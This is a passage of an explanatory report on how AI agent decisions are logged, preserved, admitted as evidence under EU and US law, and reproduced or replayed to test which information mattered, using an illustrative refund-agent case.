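The argument for deleting records early is that keeping them reduces everyone's privacy but helps very few people. If one session in 100,000 leads to a dispute, the operator will have stored the other 99,999 unnecessarily. An agent's context can contain a whole inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Stored data can leak, or end up in a court case unrelated to the people it describes.

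Early deletion seems to make most sense for ordinary conversation, while the case for keeping records seems much stronger when the agent has moved money or decided something about a person. An operator could delete most text after a month but keep the context behind each payment for as long as someone could sue over it. This policy would still lose evidence of harm from inaction, such as when an agent read a warning and did nothing.

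Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, because the next hash no longer matches. Sharif's draft replaces the erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier and hash and states why it was deleted. Checking software then accepts the break. A dishonest operator could also use a tombstone to remove a damaging record, so someone should check that there is a real erasure request for each one.

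A hash that remains after its text is erased can be a privacy risk. If the text was short and predictable, such as a name and a refund amount, someone could easily test guesses against the hash. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this if the operator deletes the random value along with the text.

### Record-keeping and disclosure duties in Europe

| Rule | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
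|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep those logs for at least six months | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report and investigate serious incidents | In application since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
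| Revised Product Liability Directive | Defendants disclose evidence to claimants with a plausible case | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| MiFID II and related rules | Firms that trade by algorithm keep detailed records | In application since January 2018 |

The postponement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Sharif's draft, from August 2026, still gives the old date. The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent probably falls into neither group, so the shop may never have a logging duty under the act.

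Even where Article 12 applies, it may not guarantee a record of what an agent knew. The European Commission's *Article 12* calls for logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It sets minimum contents, including the input data that led to a match, only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, a company could argue that a timestamped list of tool calls is enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much stricter reading in workflows that combine people and AI. On that reading, even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

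Providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and data protection law can change the six-month minimum, according to the text reproduced in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same limit for deployers, the organisations that use a system. A deployer would therefore not breach the rule if its logs lacked instructions that a model provider adds on its own servers.

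Many older systems will also be exempt from these duties. Under the amended act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Operators of agents often change the model, the instructions and the tools, so how many agents stay exempt will depend on whether courts and regulators count such updates as significant design changes.

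The European Commission's *Article 73* is more directly useful to an investigator. It gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or certain incidents involving critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the refund case, removing the 40-line cut or updating the search index would be such an alteration.

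Article 73 probably does not bind anyone yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date of 2 August 2026 did not move, and the AI Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the postponed rules. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers a draft form that companies can use to prepare in the meantime.

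The AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, the power to order companies to keep data and documents it needs to assess compliance, but only for the AI systems the office itself supervises. Such an order could stop companies from routinely deleting logs after an incident, as long as the office hears about the incident in time.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

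Suppose an agent gives someone a dangerous drug dose. The injured person could ask the court for the context of that model call, and the company would have a strong reason to produce it. The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the log under its normal schedule, because the duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. The claimant might then rely on another rule, which lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the shop recover its 900 euros.

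Financial regulation has long required detailed records of automated decisions. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and its related rules, firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. Their transaction reports identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Firms also record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time.

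An investigator can usually use these records to establish which algorithm placed an order and exactly when. The records do not necessarily include everything the algorithm received before it acted. For a conventional trading program, exchanges' own data can supply much of what is missing. For an agent that also read news articles and emails, the investigator would need a separate record of its context.

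### Preservation duties in the United States

No general US rule requires companies to log what their agents receive, but a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic data because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data cannot be replaced, a court can order measures to cure any resulting harm to the other side. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

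Suppose the shop could sue the scaffold's vendor in a US court and first considered doing so on 20 March. It would have to suspend its own deletion schedule at once. If the model provider keeps logs for 30 days, it would delete its copy of the refund decision on 2 April, so the shop would have less than two weeks to ask for it. Whether the shop has a legal duty to ask depends on whether it "controls" the provider's copy. To find control, some courts require a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept a practical ability to get it.

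The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad a preservation order can be. In May 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule for consumer ChatGPT accounts and for many API users. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, for whom OpenAI had no logs to preserve. In October 2025, the court ended the duty to preserve new logs as of late September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

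In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the restrictions on access protected users enough. The dispute concerned chatbot output rather than an agent's decision, but nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that agent logs would be exempt. The order also supports the privacy argument for deleting logs early, since the users whose chats OpenAI had to hand over were not parties to the case.

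### Getting the log admitted in a US court

A party that wants to use a log as evidence must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. For the refund log, an engineer could describe how the software captures the text and show that it does so accurately, which is a method Rule 901(b)(9) recognises. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certification has often been enough instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data that a digital process has verified, typically by comparing hashes.

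A matching hash proves that the copy in court is the same as the file the shop stored, but the shop could have falsified the file before storing it. To show that it didn't, the shop would want a timestamp from an outside authority or a matching record from the payment processor.

Anyone with a text editor could forge a log. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the evidence rules. Under the draft, a party that claims an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present real evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply to a log altered by hand.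 The committee does not think courts need the rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes.

Hearsay, broadly an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, is often a limited obstacle. Many courts hold that output a machine generates automatically is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. Text that a person wrote can be hearsay, depending on what the party offers it to prove. If the shop offers the fraud warning to prove that the customer was a fraudster, it needs an exception, such as the one for business records. If the shop offers it only to show that the scaffold received the text and did not pass it on, the warning is not hearsay, because its truth does not matter.

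Furman's report gives a close parallel from ordinary cases, in which a statement offered as evidence of someone's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. A warning is likewise relevant to what an agent had in front of it only if the warning reached the agent's context. The committee finds the separate legal category for such conditions confusing and has proposed dropping it, but a party would still need to show why the warning was relevant.

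Courts face a harder problem when a party offers an AI system's conclusions as evidence. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution" in his title. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

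In response, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters found too broad, so a revised draft covers only AI. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced its output, though other proof would be acceptable in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note also directs judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, so poor logging could count against an AI system's output in court.

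Most uses of the refund log would fall outside this draft, because the shop would offer the log to show what text a program received and what it then did, not as an expert opinion. The draft would matter if the shop asked another AI model to read the log and explain why the agent approved the refund, and offered the explanation in court. It is less clear whether the draft would cover the agent's own reasoning trace. The trace could be admitted simply as text that the model produced, but a party who offered it as a reliable account of why the agent acted would be asking the court to trust an AI system's analysis of itself.

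Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026 and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the first draft. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

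On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal judges must assess AI evidence under the existing rules.

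## Why running the agent again gives a different result

One way to check the refund log is a rerun, which means giving the model the recorded context again and seeing whether it approves the 900 euros a second time. A rerun often gives a different output even when the log is perfectly accurate, so if it ends in a refusal, the scaffold's vendor would have only a weak argument that the log is wrong or incomplete. Operators can remove some of the causes of this variation if they prepare in advance and pay for it.

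### Sampling and seeds

The largest cause, random sampling, is usually deliberate. The refund agent ran at a temperature of 1, so the software drew each token at random. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. In their customer support example, looking up the order covers the line from 0 to 0.64, and escalating the case covers it from 0.64 to 0.84. The number 0.31 therefore leads to a lookup, and 0.70 leads to an escalation.

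The random numbers used in sampling come from a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a fixed sequence. With the same seed, the same probabilities and the same number of earlier draws, the software picks the same token again. But the refund record doesn't include the seed, so nobody can recover the draws that led to the approval.

Hosted services offer only limited help with reproducing an earlier response. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes chat outputs as non-deterministic by default and says a seed setting gives some control over them. Responses also carry a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and Cohere warns that updates to its model may invalidate a seed. According to a user's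 post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked its seed setting for removal in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

An operator can avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, repeated runs often produce different text.

### Rounding and the order of addition

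Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to one or the other.

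(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1

A single model call involves billions of additions, and the rounding errors usually stay tiny. At temperature zero, they change the text only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show one such case. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead.

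### How other customers' requests affect the output

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes code that repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs these models. The result is the same every time, down to the last bit. The paper argues that the common explanation for the changing order, that a GPU's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, does not apply to an ordinary model call.

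The company attributes most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is small, a kernel may split one request's sum across several processors to keep them all busy, but in a large batch each processor can do a whole sum. The number of requests, which varies with how busy the server is, therefore affects the order of addition, even though other customers' text never enters the calculation.

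To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

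Changing the kernels was enough to remove the variation, which is strong evidence about the cause. The evidence is weaker for agents because the experiment used only one prompt and counted two texts as distinct if they differed at all. It doesn't show how often rounding would change an action such as approving a refund.

### Which choices are fragile

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. It ran each of ten exam questions 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions, using four models on four types of processor. It compared probabilities only up to the point where the texts first differed. The probability varied by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the candidate tokens, and the variation reached 5% for roughly 1% of them. Almost all of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between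 about 0.1 and 0.9.

The explanation lies in the formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities. Rounding disturbs all the scores by similar amounts. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of the first by about:

change in *p* ≈ *p* × (1 − *p*) × change in the gap

If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by only about 0.1 percentage points.

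Fu and colleagues therefore suggest using the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive its output is to rounding. An investigator could use saved probabilities to check whether a choice was close. Fu and colleagues tested only fairly small models, each on a single processor and in BF16, so the exact figures may not carry over to large hosted models. Many services also don't return probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from 23% of the working endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. If a model reasons before it acts, the token that names the action may be almost certain because the model has already chosen the action in its reasoning. In that case, the close choice is earlier in the text.

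### What identical outputs cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model on one GPU. Ordinary software took 26 seconds, the lab's first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced tokens per second by 24% to 36%. The loss can be worse when only some customers need identical outputs, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, a single request for deterministic output cut the total from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

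An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the ordinary, fast way and then checks them. The server recomputes a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always run in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the wrong one and continues from there. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no corrections. The server checks only requests that ask for deterministic output. In the test with 11 requests, it still produced 911 tokens per second.

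Two later designs try to reduce the overhead further. *MarginGate* (2026) runs the check only where the leading tokens have similar scores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured performance losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant kernels. Its system instead processes each prompt on its own, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method, but it suits busy servers, because on a quiet one most of the batch is padding.

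An operator could plausibly accept the overhead of this method for an agent that moves money. The method would probably have to cover whole sessions, because the operator can't tell in advance which call will produce the payment. It also has to be running when the agent makes the decision. If the original call ran on an ordinary server, a deterministic rerun will give the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the agent originally gave.

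### Changed hardware, software and models

Deterministic methods also depend on everything else staying the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel versions, number formats and the way the operator splits the model across several GPUs. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared on that test, though small ones remained on others. The extra precision needs more memory and computation, and customers of hosted services usually can't choose it.

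Providers also change the models they serve. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression to lower precision, and new system prompts as possible changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

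That comes to about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at a steady rate, there is roughly a one in five chance that an endpoint will have changed when an investigator reruns a decision three months later. The rate varies considerably between providers, and the method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but either could alter the result of a rerun.

The scaffold can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model, and reports that the API was unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another added an instruction to keep answers short. The third contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software removed older reasoning from the context on every later turn,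 so the model no longer had the reasons for its earlier edits. Anthropic's use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated changes hid the bug. An investigator who tested the same task in a fresh session would also have missed the bug, because it appeared only after an idle hour.

The provider may eventually stop offering the model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that a vendor who controls a remote service can change the model or withdraw it. If the weights are public, an investigator can keep a copy and run it for years on compatible hardware and software. Otherwise, only the provider can run the model again, and only if it has kept the weights. A newer model from the same family is not a substitute, because it may respond quite differently to the same context. An operator who expects a dispute should therefore ask the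 provider early to preserve the model as well as the logs.

### A changed world and parallel agents

If the investigator reruns the whole session with live tools, the context will probably change. In a rerun on 4 March, the refund agent's account history tool would return a new line showing the 900 euros the agent paid the day before. Someone may also have updated the search index, so it now returns the 500-euro limit. A refusal under these conditions would be very weak evidence about the original decision. A live rerun could also pay the customer again. Investigators can avoid both problems by giving the agent the recorded tool outputs instead of calling the tools.

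Sometimes the tool's answer depends on chance events, such as a request that times out on one run and succeeds on the next. In systems with several agents, the outcome can also depend on timing. Suppose a lead agent asks one subagent to check for fraud and another to check the refund limit, and the scaffold calls the lead agent's model as soon as either result arrives. The model may approve the refund if the limit arrives before the fraud warning, but refuse it if the warning arrives first. Even if the scaffold waits for both results, it may put them in the context in order of arrival, and that order may change the model's response. Fixing a seed doesn't prevent any of this. To repeat such a run, an investigator needs a record of when each result arrived and which results each model call received.

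### How small differences grow

Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text. Gond and colleagues compared answers generated one at a time with answers to the same prompts generated on a busy server. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for long.

In an agent, a different phrase can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information. If each step has a probability *p* of diverging from the original, the chance that a rerun follows the original path for *n* steps is:

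(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a rerun has a 2% chance of departing from the original path at each step, the chance that it follows that path through a 40-step run is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Over 200 steps, that chance falls below 2%. These figures are rough because they assume that the steps are independent and that a rerun never returns to the original path.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect in 60,000 runs of coding agents, running 500 programming tasks ten times each with 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. For one agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, so removing the random draws delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

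In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

When the agents sampled at random, they often succeeded and failed at the same task on different attempts. One agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. Its overall success rate was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs of the full set of tasks. Statistics over many reruns can therefore be informative even when a single rerun is not.

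A rerun can take a different path and still end in the same action. For example, the refund agent might word its reasoning differently but still approve the payment. An investigator studying one decision can also start the rerun from the context recorded at the decision point, which keeps differences in earlier steps from building up.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

| Cause of variation | What exact repetition requires | Can a customer of a hosted service arrange it? |
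|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The original seed and the same sampling software | Only where the provider supports seeds, and often not exactly |
| Batching | Deterministic computation in both the original run and the rerun | Only if the provider offers it |
| Hardware and software | The same type and number of GPUs and the same software versions | Rarely |
| Updated or retired model | The original weights | Only if the weights are public |
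| Changed scaffold | The original version of the scaffold's code and settings | Yes, if the operator runs the scaffold and kept them |
| Changed world | The recorded tool outputs | Yes, for tools the scaffold runs |
| Timing between agents | The recorded order of results | Yes, if the scaffold logged it |

An operator can repeat a decision exactly if it has its own hardware, a saved copy of the model and deterministic software. The main drawbacks are slower computation and the work of preserving old hardware and software. An outsider who uses a hosted service can rarely repeat a decision exactly. The provider could do more, but it may not have recorded which requests shared a batch with the one being investigated.

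Some of what an exact rerun needs can be permanently lost. Nobody can recover an unsaved seed from the log alone, or run a model after its owner has deleted every copy of the weights. The shop can't guarantee an exact repeat of the refund decision, however much it spends, because the agent ran at temperature 1 with no recorded seed.

But the shop's evidence doesn't depend on an exact repeat. Suppose the recorded context gave the agent a 10% chance of approving the refund. Nine out of ten reruns would then end differently, even if the log were completely accurate. A refusal in the rerun would therefore be very weak evidence that someone had altered the log, and the court would learn more from the hashes, the outside timestamps and the payment processor's records. If those are consistent with the log, it proves that the model received the note about the earlier refund and did not receive line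 52.

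## Replaying a run from its record and testing which information mattered

The log shows that the refund agent never received line 52, but not whether the fraud warning on that line would have stopped the payment. To test this, investigators can replay the run from the same log, using the recorded outputs instead of making new model and tool calls. At the decision point, they change one piece of information and run the model again.

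### How recording and replay work

Most of a scaffold is ordinary code that does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. A run can vary only at certain points, such as model calls, tool calls and readings of the clock. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, call these points boundaries. Record and replay works as follows:

1. The developer marks every boundary in the scaffold's code.
2. During the original run, the software saves what went into each boundary, what came out, and its place in the sequence.
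3. To replay the run, the investigator starts the same version of the scaffold with the same initial input.
4. At each boundary, the software compares the new request with the stored one. If they match, it returns the stored output without calling the model or the tool. If they differ, it stops and reports the mismatch.

The refund run has five boundaries: the policy search, the first model call, the account history tool, the second model call and the refund. In a replay, the scaffold receives the stored 61 lines of account history, cuts them after line 40 as before, and builds the context for the second model call. If this context matches the stored one, the software returns the recorded approval. No money moves, because the result of the refund also comes from the record.

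Systems differ in how they match requests to stored outputs. Chronicle matches them by counting calls, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third stored output. It reports an error if the number of calls changes, but it can miss a change in their order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each output by a hash of the request, so a changed request has no stored answer. A hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests that received different answers, such as two checks of the same bank balance. It is safest for an investigator to check both the position and the content of each request, as Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Repair or Resample?*.

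### What a matching replay proves

If a replay finishes without a mismatch, the stored outputs and the scaffold's code account for every request the scaffold made, so the record is complete enough to step through. In the refund case, this would confirm that the 40-line cut, not an unlogged step, produced the context.

This holds only if no part of the replay ran live without being noticed. If a developer forgets to mark a database query, the replay will query today's database and may continue without an error. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that catches some of these omissions. For example, a component that reads the clock without recording the time passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) records all of an agent's network traffic and then replays the run with no network access, so a forgotten outside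 call can't go through. All 250 test replays were faithful to the recordings.

Saving the model's responses is not enough to replay a run that uses tools. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) replayed ten test scenarios without any live model calls, but only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to completion, because the software had not replaced the tools with recorded responses.

The replay returns the stored approval without running the model, so a match doesn't explain why the model approved the refund. A match also doesn't prove that the record is true, since a consistently forged log would match too. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes replay as a test of internal consistency, which also doesn't show whether the outside world still resembles what it was during the run.

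### Running part of the run live

Chawla and Koul's "cut-point replay" uses recorded results at some boundaries, such as model calls, and runs others live, usually with new code. They tested it on six small incidents they built from known types of failure. In one, a request to trade about $1,000 of stock became an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test used the recorded response to the first model call and ran the trading tool live, with and without a new safety check. In all six incidents, the faulty code failed the test and the corrected code passed.

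Chronicle's recording added a median of 23 microseconds per recorded call, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Full replay produced no divergence in 20 repetitions, but simple code that always gives the same answer stood in for the models. The replays therefore show that Chronicle stores and retrieves outputs correctly, not that it would capture everything in a real agent. Each incident had only three steps, with no loops or retries, and Chronicle can't yet record parallel tool calls. The low overhead is easier to believe than the replay result, because Chawla and Koul also timed calls to a small real model and could not detect any slowdown.

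The shop could use cut-point replay to check whether the fraud warning reached the model by a hidden route. The investigator replaces line 52 of the stored account history with a routine entry, runs the scaffold's own code on both versions, and compares the resulting contexts. If they are identical, the warning did not reach the model. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test on software that decides which AI model should handle a request. The test changes information that the software should not yet have seen, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the software's next action changes. It caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads that the researchers had planted, but passing it rules out an effect only for the changes they tried.

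Luan and colleagues tested partial replay with a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at temperature zero. They collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the step where each failure began. The software rebuilt every run exactly up to that step and then let the agents continue live. The same failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. The gap is fairly small because most replays reused only two or three steps. When replays reused at least nine steps, the failure recurred about 26 percentage points more often than in complete reruns.

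The live part still varied. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because of a rate limit. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. If an investigator corrects something and reruns the agent once, a different outcome may be due to chance.

### The same decision from different information

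A rerun that ends in the original decision can also mislead, because the agent may have taken different steps to reach it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance and data-quality cases. The paper calls the repeated runs replays, but the models generated new answers each time. On the data-quality cases, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time.

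In one case, a record had a negative trade price. All three runs ended in a decision to quarantine it, but only the first called the tool that alerts a human. The runs may agree partly because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read the model's decision. The logs don't show when that happened.

The follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), excluded unreadable decisions and recorded what each tool received and returned. With GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time on average, while the full sequences of tool calls agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, the agent called the same tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the problem each time. In one run, it searched for past fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry about 50 earlier cases. It therefore reached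 the same decision in every run without having the same information each time. Similarly, if the refund agent approved the payment again in a rerun, that would not confirm what it had read in the original run.

Agreement between logs is also weak evidence that they are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first recorded tool call from the logs of 48 runs, and the logs from repeated runs of the same case still agreed perfectly. A second record, made when each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

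### Changing one piece of information

Counterfactual replay restores a recorded decision point, changes one item, and samples what the agent does. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out the method in general form. At step *k*, the agent has a state *s_k*, which includes its instructions, its tools and the messages so far. The investigator restores *s_k* from the record, makes one change, and lets the agent continue *K* times. The effect of the change is the difference between two rates:

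effect = P(outcome | state as recorded) − P(outcome | state with one change)

Shah's software can rerun a decision unchanged, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model. The unchanged rerun is the baseline for the other four. Because reruns vary, the software reports how often an unchanged rerun matches the original action. Shah gives no match rate for a hosted model, but observed that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, reproduced the original run exactly.

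Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than testing one fact at a known decision point. If the investigator redraws the refund agent's first model call, the second call also runs again, and that alone may turn some approvals into refusals. The first step then appears to matter even if it was irrelevant. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. This rule found the right step in tests on artificial cases with known causes. Shah reports no such test on real incidents, where nobody knows the cause in advance.

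### Restoring the fraud warning

Suppose the investigator sends the recorded context of the refund decision to the same version of the model 100 times, at the original temperature of 1. The scaffold intercepts every refund request so that no money moves. The model approves the refund in 71 of the 100 samples. The investigator then restores line 52 to the account history and takes another 100 samples, of which 12 are approvals. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the standard one for two independent samples:

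difference = 0.71 − 0.12 = 0.59

standard error = √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.056

95% interval ≈ 0.59 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or about 0.48 to 0.70

The warning would have made a large difference, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to random sampling. This is strong evidence that the scaffold's cut contributed to the loss.

The 71% is also the rate at which the unchanged replay matched the original decision. If only 2 of 100 unchanged samples had approved the refund, the original decision might have been an unlikely output, or the provider might have changed something since 3 March. The investigator would have to look into that before relying on the comparison.

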